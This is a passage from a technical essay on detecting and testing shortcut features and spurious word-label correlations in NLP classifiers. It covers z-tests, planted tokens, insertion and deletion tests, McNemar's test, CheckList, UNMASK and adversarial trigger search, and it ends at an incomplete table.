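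People can still miss a phrase in any of these lists if they look only at the top. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, ran into this problem while auditing data on how people judge creative and technical work. In one task, a model predicts whether a software project's maintainers accepted a proposed change. Some titles contained a notice that a bot had merged the change, yet the data listed most of these changes as rejected. A model trained on such titles could learn to predict rejection from the notice.

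To look for leaks like this, the researchers trained a classifier on character n-grams from the titles and examined the highest-ranked ones. These included the marker "[WIP]", for "work in progress", which appeared in 1,848 titles, but not the bot's notice, which appeared in 85 of 141,644. The researchers found the notice by listing kinds of text that have nothing to do with quality, such as bot notices, signatures and web addresses, and comparing titles with and without them. The acceptance rate was 19% for titles with the notice and 86% for the others.

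The notice was rare, but its z-score of about −18 (p₀ = 0.86, n = 85) is strong evidence against it. A z-test on every phrase would have caught it easily. Reading the top of a classifier's ranking missed it because a phrase in 0.06% of titles has little weight there. The test that did find it requires someone to think of bot notices as a category. The researchers had also found this leak by hand before the audit, so the result shows that the test can recover a known problem but is weaker evidence that it can find unknown ones.

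Removing every suspect word or phrase from the data may not help much either. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a widely used collection of real and fake news. All the real articles came from one news agency, whose name appears in 99.2% of them and in 0.04% of the fake ones. Any of the statistics above would rank that name first. After Verma removed it, along with a topic field that revealed the label and thousands of duplicate articles, a simple linear classifier's F1 score fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. It was still 0.926 after Verma also deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights.

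The classifier evidently didn't need the agency's name, because the two groups of publishers also differ in writing style, through small differences in the use of thousands of words. On a separately collected set of short political claims, the classifier ranked true and false ones barely better than chance. Short claims differ from news articles in many ways, so some drop in performance was likely whatever the classifier had learned. Still, a developer who had deleted the agency's name and seen the score stay high might well have concluded that the classifier had learned to recognise false news.

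### Whether a correlation is a fault

In tasks that require understanding language, Gardner and colleagues regard any word that appears more often with one label than with others as a problem. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input changes the odds of the labels by itself. Their main example is "amazing", which most reviewers use as praise but which doesn't determine a review's label by itself. A dataset that tests understanding should therefore contain "amazing" as often in negative reviews as in positive ones.

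This is fairly easy to accept for natural language inference, where there is no good reason for the word "sleeping" in a hypothesis to make a contradiction more likely. It is harder to accept for sentiment, because "amazing" does carry information about what the reviewer thought. Suppose that 90% of reviews containing it are positive, both in training and in use. When the rest of a review is ambiguous, a classifier that relies on the word will be right 90% of the time, while one that has learned from balanced data to ignore it will be right half the time.

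Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful to a system meant to sort real reviews accurately. Much of the disagreement is therefore about purpose. A researcher who wants to measure linguistic competence should remove the correlation, while a company that wants correct labels should keep it for as long as it holds. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition suits the company better. They call a correlation an artifact if it exists in the training data but would not exist in ideal data for the task. By that definition, the news agency's name is an artifact but "amazing" is not. Mateos Salles and colleagues also note that some links between tokens and labels are meaningful.

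It's also unclear where balancing should stop. Once every single word is balanced, "not amazing" may still appear more often in negative reviews. Balancing pairs of words leaves the same problem with triples, and so on. If whole texts were balanced, each text would have every label equally often, and there would be nothing left to learn. Gardner and colleagues stop at single words, and acknowledge that their definition of a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary.

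Even single words are hard to balance in practice. One approach is to have people make small edits to existing texts and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions, this removes the bias if the edits change the label half the time for every word. They checked this on an edited dataset of yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, where the median word had its label changed in 43% of edits, and almost all words in the edited questions fell within the range expected from chance. They also checked a dataset of film reviews in which every edit changed the label. The edited reviews showed about as much correlation between words and labels as the originals, probably because words the editors left alone now appeared with the opposite label.

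I find it hard to see how a statistic could settle which correlations are faults, and Spangher and colleagues argue that none can.

Whether an association is spurious depends on how it arose. A feature's link to a label might reflect the quality of the work or only how someone gathered the data, and the counts can be identical in both cases. The researchers therefore record the results of several tests for each suspect word or phrase, and the assumption behind each test, then state a judgement that others can challenge.

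Similarly, for each word that passes the z-test, someone preparing a certificate can write down whether its link with the label should also hold in the data named in the certificate.

### Which correlations a classifier learns

A classifier is more likely to have learned to associate a word with a label if the word has a high z for that label. Gardner and colleagues tested this by giving classifiers one-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. A classifier trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a classifier trained on an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers point out, so the classifiers may treat the same words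 differently inside a sentence.

When a token separates the labels perfectly, a classifier can come to depend on it almost completely. Mateos Salles and colleagues showed this with LoRA, a low-compute training method that leaves a language model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They inserted one date at a random place in every training review of one class and in no review of the other. When they then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, the classifier assigned 24,686 of them to the class that had contained dates in training. When they put the training dates in the other class instead, the classifier assigned 24,488 to that class. A classifier trained without dates split the test reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

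A simple word count could miss this shortcut. The researchers' software can generate a new date for each text, and its example settings cover two centuries, or about 73,000 days. If it added dates to 12,500 reviews this way, most of the dates used would appear only once. No individual date would pass the z-test, even though the presence of any date predicts the label. Developers can avoid this problem by replacing all dates with one marker before counting, and doing the same for numbers and web addresses.

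Mateos Salles and colleagues also varied how heavily they planted tokens and the adapter's rank, which determines how many weights it adds. They measured dependence as the gap in accuracy between test reviews with tokens planted as in training and clean ones. When they planted one token in half of a class's reviews, the gap generally grew with rank. With heavier planting, where the added tokens made up 10% of each affected text, it usually shrank. For the smallest model on film reviews, it fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64. Both settings had exceptions. On a set of common-sense questions, the same model's gap under heavy planting was 9.5 points at rank 1 and 10.0 at rank 64.

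The gap is also an imperfect measure of dependence. A classifier that labels 98% of clean reviews correctly can gain at most two percentage points from the planted tokens, however much it relies on them. Higher ranks and larger models may therefore seem more robust partly because they are more accurate on clean text. Testing the classifier on reviews where the token appears with the wrong label would avoid this problem.

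The researchers suggest checking a trained classifier's attention weights for signs of a shortcut. These weights determine how much each token contributes when the model processes another. If a classifier relies on a few planted tokens, its attention should concentrate on them, and the entropy of the weights should fall. In one example, the entropy was 6.9 for a review with planted dates and 7.6 for a review without them. The researchers propose investigating if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of that for the other. This check can point to a class but doesn't identify the suspect words. It can also give false alarms, because shorter texts have fewer tokens to attend to and therefore lower entropy. If attention were spread evenly, a class whose texts were about a quarter shorter could trigger the warning with no shortcut present.

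Natural correlations are seldom as strong as those created by the planted dates. Zhou and colleagues studied weaker ones by changing how often they inserted "honestly" into business reviews. In the strongest version, the share of reviews containing the word rose in equal steps from 0% at one star to 100% at five stars. In the weaker versions, they multiplied these rates by 0.8 or 0.6. Reversing the pattern usually did less harm to classifiers trained on the weaker versions.

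When the strength dropped from 1 to 0.8, the average contribution of "honestly" to a five-star prediction, as estimated by an attribution method called SHAP, fell from 1.58 to 0.53. Statistics computed only from texts containing the word would not have predicted this. Lowering the strength to 0.8 multiplies every rate by 0.8, which reduces the number of reviews with "honestly" but doesn't change their mix of ratings. If all ratings are equally common, 40% of the reviews with the word have five stars at every strength, so the pointwise mutual information between the word and a five-star rating is always 1 bit. A likely reason for the drop is that, at full strength, a review without "honestly" never has five stars, so the word's absence is informative too. Mutual information includes this effect because it averages over texts with and without the word.

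Zhou and colleagues also planted a shortcut that no list of training words could fully describe. They began each comment with a sentence naming a country or a city, and made countries more common with some emotions and cities with others. The test comments used countries and cities absent from the training set. BERT's accuracy still fell from 91.5% to 33.7% when they reversed the pattern, so it had learned the difference between the two categories. A developer who tested only the names that appeared in training would find only some of the words that mislead this classifier.

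What a classifier learns also depends on which other features predict the label. In 2026 experiments on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, classifiers were trained on texts in which two features always occurred together. For example, one class contained Spanish code and the other English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the classifier separated them by language. The outcomes across 37 features were used to give each feature a strength score, similar to a chess rating. For pairs left out of the calculation, the classifier learned the feature with the higher score 92% of the time. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying and flattery were among the weakest.

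In the same experiments, when two features were close in strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the classifier learned, so no statistic computed from the data could have predicted the outcome. The researchers also added counterexamples, in which the weaker feature determined the label. Their effect depended on how many there were, not on what fraction of the training set they made up. The experiments relied heavily on automated tools, and the researcher in charge thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong. If the result about counterexamples holds for single words, a developer should record how many training texts contain a suspect word but have the opposite label, as well as the word's z.

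## Testing a suspect word by adding and removing it

Word counts give a developer a list of suspect words, but the trained classifier may not use all of them. To find out whether it uses a particular word, the developer can add the word to texts that lack it (an insertion test) or remove it from texts that contain it (a deletion test), leave the rest of each text unchanged, and compare the classifier's outputs before and after. Both tests require only the ability to run the classifier, so a company can test a product it has bought without seeing the training data.

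### An insertion test step by step

Suppose a company wants to use a classifier that labels customer reviews "positive" or "negative", and it suspects that "honestly" pushes the classifier toward "positive". It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose base inputs that don't contain the word, for example 1,000 reviews.
2. Copy each review and insert the word where grammar allows. "The delivery took three weeks" becomes "Honestly, the delivery took three weeks".
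3. Make another copy and insert a control word in the same place, such as "Actually, the delivery took three weeks".
4. Run the classifier on all three versions. For each edited copy, record how much the probability of "positive" changed and whether the predicted label changed. The share of inputs whose label changed is the flip rate.
5. Repeat with the words in other positions.

The control word should be a matched control, meaning that it has no suspected link to either label but otherwise resembles the suspect in grammatical role, frequency and number of tokens. *CLASP* (2026) describes a strict version, used to train a detector for strings that corrupt the internal state of some language models. It inserts harmless strings into the same files, at the same character positions as the harmful ones, so that only the content of the strings differs. The text-editing tool *perturber* (2026)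 has a reference condition that returns the text unchanged. That is useful for checking whether a classifier gives the same answer twice, but it can't show what inserting an arbitrary word does.

Any single control word may have an unnoticed link to a label, so it is safer to use several. With 20 control words, a suspect word that is ordinary has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the highest flip rate.

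The company should record probabilities as well as label flips, because flips depend on how close the base inputs were to the boundary between the labels. If "honestly" lowers one review's probability of "negative" from 99% to 80%, the label stays the same. The same shift in log-odds would take another review from 90% to 27% and flip its label.

### Which inputs to use

The most informative base inputs are those whose true label differs from the one the suspect word is thought to trigger. Adding "honestly" can't flip a review to "positive" if the classifier already labels it "positive". If adding the word to a complaint makes the classifier label it "positive", the word has outweighed the rest of the text and caused an error. An ordinary test set may contain very few examples in which the word and the true label conflict (five in 10,000 in the earlier worked example), but an insertion test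 can create a thousand.

Measuring flip rates doesn't require true labels, since it only involves comparing the classifier's outputs on two versions of the same text. The company can therefore measure them on unlabelled text from the domain where it intends to use the classifier, choosing base inputs that the classifier labels "negative". If adding the word changes the classifier's label but not the true label, at least one of the classifier's two answers is wrong, though the company can't tell which without true labels.

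### A paired test

Even a harmless word will flip a few labels. McNemar's test checks whether an edit turns right answers wrong more often than it turns wrong answers right. With b for the number that become wrong and c for the number that become right, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the edit had no tendency either way, b and c would be about equal, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose the company gets these results on 1,000 labelled reviews:

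| | "Honestly" | Control word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers that became wrong | 60 | 9 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 12 | 8 |
| Flip rate | 7.2% | 1.7% |
| Change in accuracy | −4.8 points | −0.1 points |
| McNemar's statistic | 48² / 72 = 32 | 1² / 17 ≈ 0.06 |

Chance would produce a statistic of 32 less than once in ten million tries. The control's result is entirely ordinary.

These two results each compare an edited copy with the original, but the company wants to compare "honestly" with the control, so it can run McNemar's test directly on the two edited copies. The classifier gets 47 fewer reviews right with "honestly" than with the control. Its correctness can differ between the two copies on at most 72 + 17 = 89 reviews, so the statistic is at least 47² / 89 = 24.8.

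McNemar's test on right and wrong answers can miss a strong push toward one label. If the classifier had wrongly labelled many satisfied reviews "negative", adding "honestly" would correct some of those errors and create new ones, and the two effects could cancel out. The company can avoid this by comparing the number of reviews that move from "negative" to "positive" (b) with the number that move the other way (c), which also works on unlabelled text. With either version, it should count each review only once, even if it tested the word in several positions, because results from the same review aren't independent. It should also report the flip rates, since even a trivial effect will be statistically significant if there are enough inputs.

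### How much difference a control makes

Experiments on language inference show that an insertion test can mislead without a control. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) added phrases that are always true to the end of the hypothesis, which leaves the correct label unchanged. One phrase, "and false is not true", contains a negation word, while another, "and true is true", does not. The edited sentences are odd, but people who labelled examples with "and true is true" agreed with the original label 91% of the time.

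Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, ran these tests on three classifiers trained on MNLI. XLNet is a language model from the same period as BERT and RoBERTa.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unedited | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% |
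| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% |

BERT's score drops 28.7 points from the first column to the last, but "not" accounts for only 3.9 of them, because the phrase without "not" already lowers the score by 24.8. The drop due to "not" is 5.3 points for RoBERTa and 11.0 for XLNet. All three figures are rough, because the phrases also differ in length and in the word "false".

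The sharp fall in accuracy after the researchers inserted a negation word is poor evidence for the negation shortcut. A classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction should have mislabelled pairs as contradictions. Instead, BERT and XLNet mostly went wrong by labelling entailment pairs "neutral", and RoBERTa by labelling neutral pairs "entailment". The models made the same kinds of error with "and true is true", which contains no negation.

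The effect of an added phrase also depended on its position and how often it was repeated. XLNet's accuracy fell by about 20% when Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" once to the hypothesis, but it recovered almost completely as they repeated the phrase up to five times. Adding the phrase to the premise had little effect. A test that uses only one phrase in one position could therefore be misleading.

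Adding a random string can also flip a label. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon on unlabelled tweets about airlines. They added a random web address or user name to each tweet and counted a failure if the label changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. The failure rates were 9.6% for Microsoft, 13.4% for Google and 24.8% for Amazon. A suspect word with a 15% failure rate on Amazon's classifier would therefore have had less effect than a random web address or user name.

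These tests were part of CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues adapted from software testing. Adding a web address is an invariance test, because the prediction should stay the same. In a directional test, the prediction should move a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive. But when the researchers added negative phrases like this, Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

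CheckList also generates short texts from templates. In "I am a [group] [noun]", a tester can change one word at a time, and the sentiment should stay neutral. A BERT classifier labelled these sentences negative for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian", but positive for "Asian" and "straight". The commercial classifiers labelled them all neutral, but the researchers say this shows only that those classifiers were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. Templates give close control over the text, but the sentences don't look much like real inputs, and a word that decides the label of a five-word sentence may have no effect on the label of a 200-word review.

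Testers also need ideas about what to test. In a two-hour study with 18 participants, those who received CheckList's list of language abilities found an average of 5.5 bugs they considered worth fixing, compared with 2.2 for those without it. Adding the template tools raised the average to 6.2. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applies this kind of testing to language models that receive their task through a prompt.

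### What removing the word adds

Deleting a suspect word tests whether it is necessary for a classifier's prediction, and inserting it into other texts tests whether it is sufficient. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) calls a word necessary for a label to the extent that changing the word would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding the word to a text with another label would produce the first label. These definitions concern true labels, but the distinction also applies to a classifier's predictions.

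Inserting a suspect word is a more direct test for a single-word shortcut than deleting it, because insertion shows whether the word can override the rest of the text. Suppose a classifier labels a review "positive" if it contains either "Spielberg" or several words of praise. Deleting "Spielberg" from admiring reviews won't change their labels, because the praise is enough, but inserting the name into critical reviews will change all their labels to "positive".

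Deletion also requires texts that contain the word, which may be scarce, but it tests the word where writers put it. If a word matters only alongside another word, as in the token-in-context pattern of Bastings and colleagues, deleting it from texts that contain both words will change the classifier's output, while inserting it into random texts usually won't.

Both tests become hard to interpret if the edit changes the correct label. Replacing a director's name shouldn't affect a review's sentiment, so any change in the predicted label is a fault. Removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" reverses the sentence's meaning, so a good classifier's prediction should change. For words like this, Joshi and colleagues recommend comparing examples that contain the same feature but have different correct labels.

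Those comparisons also have a weakness, because changing the label means changing something else in the text. Joshi and colleagues showed this with word overlap. A large RoBERTa classifier got 56.2% of the non-entailment pairs right on the test set that McCoy and colleagues built for this shortcut, but 93.6% on non-entailment pairs from MNLI that also had high overlap. The constructed pairs use passives and other grammar that is rare in MNLI, so some of the errors probably come from unfamiliar grammar rather than the shortcut.

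Deleting a word can also leave broken text, unlike anything in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the classifier's output on such text depends partly on its random starting weights, because it was not trained on anything similar. They compared five ways of removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. For RoBERTa on short film-review texts, deleting tokens lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than keeping them but preventing the model from attending to them. Removing one word from a long review should do much less damage, but it may matter in a short message.

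Hase and colleagues recommend training classifiers on texts with missing tokens, which made them up to 22.9 points more accurate on such texts. This doesn't help someone who must decide whether to approve an existing classifier, since retraining would produce a different one.

A tester can also replace the word instead of deleting it. *Double Trouble* (2021) describes a version of the deletion test that substitutes BERT's top suggestion for the missing word. This keeps the text more natural, but the new word may itself be linked to a label. A tester could try several replacements and check whether the results agree.

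### Rewriting the text

Some suspects, such as phrases with many variants, are hard to remove without rewriting a whole sentence. The rewritten text is called a counterfactual edit, a version that differs from the original in one chosen respect. Researchers first had people write these edits. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), workers turned negative film reviews into positive ones without making unnecessary changes. These edits change the correct label, so a good classifier should change its answer too. To test a shortcut word, the editor instead removes the word while keeping the correct label the same.

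Rewriting can introduce new problems. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) warns that people or programs told to avoid negation may simply adopt another shortcut. Language models also make changes that nobody requested. In *RATE* (2024), Reber, Richardson and colleagues showed how much this can matter. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rewrite each review to change whether it began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors. A separate model that scores text quality gave the corrected reviews higher scores, so beginning with a vowel appeared to lower the score.

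To keep spelling from affecting the comparison, the researchers rewrote each text twice. The first rewrite changed the property being tested, and the second restored it. They then compared the two rewrites, which both had correct spelling, instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original. The estimated effect of beginning with a vowel stayed near zero, however many spelling errors they had added. They got a similar result for the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier.

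The double rewrite serves as a matched control. It works if the model makes the same unintended changes in both directions and those changes don't alter the effect of the property under test. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so price is no longer much of an obstacle.

### UNMASK

UNMASK, the method of Ravuru and Srivastava, combines a search of the training data with counterfactual edits. Its first stage takes 5,000 training examples and shows them to GPT-4o in batches of 40, without their labels. GPT-4o proposes surface patterns that recur in the texts and writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The pattern for negation, for instance, is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 words such as "not", "never" and "don't". (The odds ratio of 2.86 that the researchers' introduction gives for "never" is the figure for this whole group in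 their detailed results.)

Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and the program merges near-duplicates. For MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172. The program then uses 70% of the examples to test whether each pattern is associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests. It keeps a pattern only if the association also holds in the other 30% and the odds ratio is at least 1.5 in both sets. Ten patterns go forward after a final ranking for strength, frequency and variety.

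The next stage is a quick screen of the trained classifier. It takes examples that contain the pattern but don't have its associated label, and checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often on them than on examples without the pattern. Both BERT and RoBERTa did so for all ten MNLI patterns. This doesn't establish that the classifiers use the patterns, because texts with a pattern may also differ in other ways.

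Ravuru and Srivastava use GPT-4o to rewrite examples so that the pattern is removed but the correct label stays the same. GPT-4o may not simply swap in synonyms. Code then confirms that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the intended label, and the edit is rejected if the two labels differ. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a classifier uses a pattern if removing it lowers the average probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points, with a p-value below 0.01 in a paired t-test.

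These are their results for MNLI. The number of pairs is the number of original texts with an accepted edit, and the change is the average change in BERT's probability for the associated label, in percentage points.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Change | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
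| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
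| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

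The last row has the highest odds ratio, but it is weak evidence that a classifier can ignore a strong association, because the test was inconclusive for BERT. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that passed. The pattern failed because only 27 pairs were available. The researchers calculate that a test this small had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. A test would need about 120 pairs to have an 80% chance of passing their threshold.

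The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are better evidence. Both classifiers received the same edited texts, and RoBERTa's probability hardly changed (p = 0.91) for the pattern with "there" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis. A developer who replaces one model with another trained on the same data should therefore repeat the tests.

UNMASK has no matched control, so some of the measured change may come from the rewriting itself. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 inference examples. If a tenth of the edited contradictions had really become neutral and BERT had responded by lowering its contradiction probability from 90% to 10%, the average would fall by 8 points, about the size of the measured effect of negation words. This estimate is pessimistic because the five failures were borderline cases, such as "never"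 softened to "rarely". Comparing each edit with a rewrite of similar size that kept the negation word would show how much of the change comes from removing the word.

The edits also remove several patterns at once when they occur in the same text, so the changes in the table are upper limits for each pattern alone. On the CivilComments toxicity data, all ten patterns passed on both classifiers under joint removal, but the interjection pattern no longer passed on BERT when the researchers removed one pattern at a time (p = 0.068).

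Six of the ten CivilComments patterns include words for demographic groups. Together they cover six of the eight identities that the dataset's creators had marked by hand, missing only "male" and "female", although UNMASK was not given those marks. When the researchers ranked single words by pointwise mutual information with the label, the top ten were all insults and covered none of the eight identities. A short list like this can miss identity words because their link with toxicity is weaker than that of insults, but a longer list might well have included them.

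### Repairing the classifier

Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to reduce the classifiers' dependence on them. One method retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of examples with and without each pattern for every label. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. Earlier researchers had reached 70.1% on BERT with hand-labelled groups.

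Groups based on single words scored lower with this method, at 64.8%, or 68.2% using only words that passed UNMASK's statistical checks. But with another repair method, the single words gave 69.3% and the UNMASK patterns only 66.0%, so finding better patterns doesn't guarantee a better repair.

For MNLI, the best method trained the main classifier alongside a simple model given only the patterns, to make the main classifier less likely to learn them. BERT's accuracy on McCoy and colleagues' word-overlap test rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. Guessing would give 50%, so BERT still had a serious weakness. The researchers also repeated their removal test on repaired versions of BERT. Retraining the last layer had reduced the average effect of the patterns by 62%. More than a third of the effect remained, so a repaired classifier needs the same tests as a new one.

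### Whether the edits can test sentiment words

Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK with BERT on two sentiment datasets, IMDB (long film reviews) and SST-2 (much shorter film-review texts), and found no patterns that the model used. The ten patterns for each dataset were lists of words such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", with average odds ratios of about 5. Eight of the IMDB patterns and five of the SST-2 patterns occurred often enough to test. Removing them changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.67 points on IMDB and 0.26 points on SST-2, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

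The researchers regard this as the correct result because the task measures sentiment words. They also write that the classifier has learned to ignore these correlations, but that doesn't follow. The edit has to preserve the sentiment, so a favourable review must still contain signs of approval after the editor removes "superb". A classifier that only counts favourable words would find two in "A superb film, and I loved it" and two in the edited version, "I loved it and would happily watch it again", so its output would stay the same. It would pass the test even though it depends entirely on individual words.

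An edit that preserves the label can sometimes reveal that a classifier depends on a word that is relevant to the task. On CivilComments, removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, although the human reviewer found that 49 of 50 edited comments had kept their correct label. Evidently BERT often failed to recognise the toxicity that remained. Since the test can reveal such dependence, the sentiment result suggests that BERT could recognise approval without the listed words, at least in one training run, and so did not need them for its predictions.

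Adding "superb" or "excellent" to a text that remains negative, for example by attributing the praise to someone else, tests whether the word is sufficient for a positive prediction, which removing it doesn't show. CheckList has a template for this, with sentences such as "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty". BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on SST-2 got 38.8% and 30.0% of these wrong. Some of the errors may come from the unusual sentence structure and not from the word of praise. Replacing "excellent" with a neutral word such as "tall" would control for this.

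## Searching the whole vocabulary for unsuspected words

If nobody suspects a particular word, a developer can run the insertion test on every token in the classifier's vocabulary and look for triggers, which are words or phrases that move predictions toward one label on most inputs. Because this search doesn't use the training data, it can find words that a count of the training set would miss, including words that never occur there, such as the unseen country names that caused errors in Zhou and colleagues' classifier.

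### Trying every token

BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. Adding each one to 200 inputs takes 6 million runs of the classifier, or 50 minutes at 2,000 runs a second. That covers one position in the text, such as the start, and each further position takes another 50 minutes. Testing all 900 million possible two-token phrases on the same inputs would take 180 billion runs, or nearly three years.

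The assumed speed is realistic for short texts. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) replaced each word in about a thousand texts, one at a time, with every word in BERT's vocabulary. On one graphics processor, this took 197 hours for news articles averaging 43 words and 115 hours for film reviews averaging 32 words, or roughly 1,800 and 2,300 runs a second.

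For each word, Xu and colleagues recorded the share of correctly classified texts whose label could be changed by substituting that word for a single word in the text. The average word could change the label of 9.1% of the news articles and 16.2% of the reviews. For the top 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 30 words, the share reached 38.7% and 49.4%. These rates are high partly because each word could go in any of 30 or 40 positions per text, and partly because each substitution also removes a word. If "dull" is the only criticism in a review, replacing it with almost anything may change the label.

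A word that flips the classifier's prediction on a tenth of the texts may be quite ordinary. The rest of the vocabulary serves as the control, so a suspected shortcut has to flip noticeably more predictions than other words do.

Some words will also stand out by chance. Suppose each harmless token has a 2% chance of flipping any given input. Among 30,000 tokens, about two would flip at least 14 of the 200 inputs, a rate of 7%. On new inputs, their rate would return to about 2%. The developer should therefore keep some inputs out of the search and test the highest-ranked words on those.

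### Using gradients to search faster

Searching for phrases requires a cheaper method. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the trigger t that minimises

average over texts x of L(target label, f(t; x))

Here f(t; x) is the classifier's output on text x with the trigger t in front. L is the loss, which is low when the classifier gives the target label a high probability. Averaging the loss over many texts favours triggers that work across texts over ones that work only on a single text.

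The search for a one-word trigger goes as follows:

1. Put a placeholder such as "the" in front of a batch of texts that don't have the target label.
2. Run the classifier and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the placeholder's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number changes.
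3. For every token in the vocabulary, estimate how much the loss would change if that token replaced the placeholder. The estimate is (e′ − e) · g, where e is the current embedding, e′ is the new token's embedding and g is the gradient.
4. Run the classifier with the most promising tokens and keep the one that gives the lowest actual loss.
5. Repeat with further batches until the trigger stops changing.

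Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the gradient were (−2, 1). If a token's embedding differs from that of "the" by (0.5, −0.1), the estimated change in loss is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.1) = −1.1. For a second token that differs by (0.1, 0.4), the estimate is +0.2. Only the first token is worth trying, because its estimate is negative.

Wallace and colleagues tried 40 candidates per step in their inference experiments. On 200 inputs, that would take 8,000 runs instead of 6 million. Trying several candidates matters because the estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the embedding. This is accurate for small changes, but swapping one token for another is a large change.

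For a phrase, the search replaces the tokens from left to right. Beam search keeps several of the best partial phrases at each position, because the best first word may not lead to the best phrase. It made little or no difference for classification but helped considerably with question answering.

The gradient may add less than one would expect. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradient search with one that draws its candidates at random, using each to find three-word triggers for a sentiment classifier. On positive film-review texts, triggers from the random search cut accuracy from 91% to 11%, and those from the gradient search cut it to 9%. The gradient helped more on negative texts, where accuracy fell from 89% to 20% with random candidates and to 9% with the gradient.

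For single tokens, testing the whole vocabulary now takes so little compute that a developer has little reason to rely on an estimate. It also requires no access to the model's internals.

### Words that name the class

The gradient search of Arockiaraj and colleagues returned "sucks lifeless lifeless" as its trigger for negative predictions. This reveals little, since the words express a negative opinion and might also change a person's mind about a review that began with them. Wallace and colleagues avoided such results by excluding a list of sentiment words from the search. Their trigger, "zoning tapping fiennes", lowered a classifier's accuracy on positive texts from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single-word trigger still lowered it to 46%.

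However, a classifier can also rely too heavily on sentiment words, and a search that excludes them can't reveal this. The search is therefore worth running both with and without the exclusion list. The developer can then check the highest-ranked sentiment words with the insertion test described earlier for "excellent".

### "Nobody" and the inference data

Wallace and colleagues got their clearest results on SNLI, where they put a single word in front of the hypothesis. They searched for words using two pre-BERT neural networks, ESIM and DA. They left a third model, a version of DA that uses ELMo embeddings instead, out of the search. The table gives accuracy on new examples.

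| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
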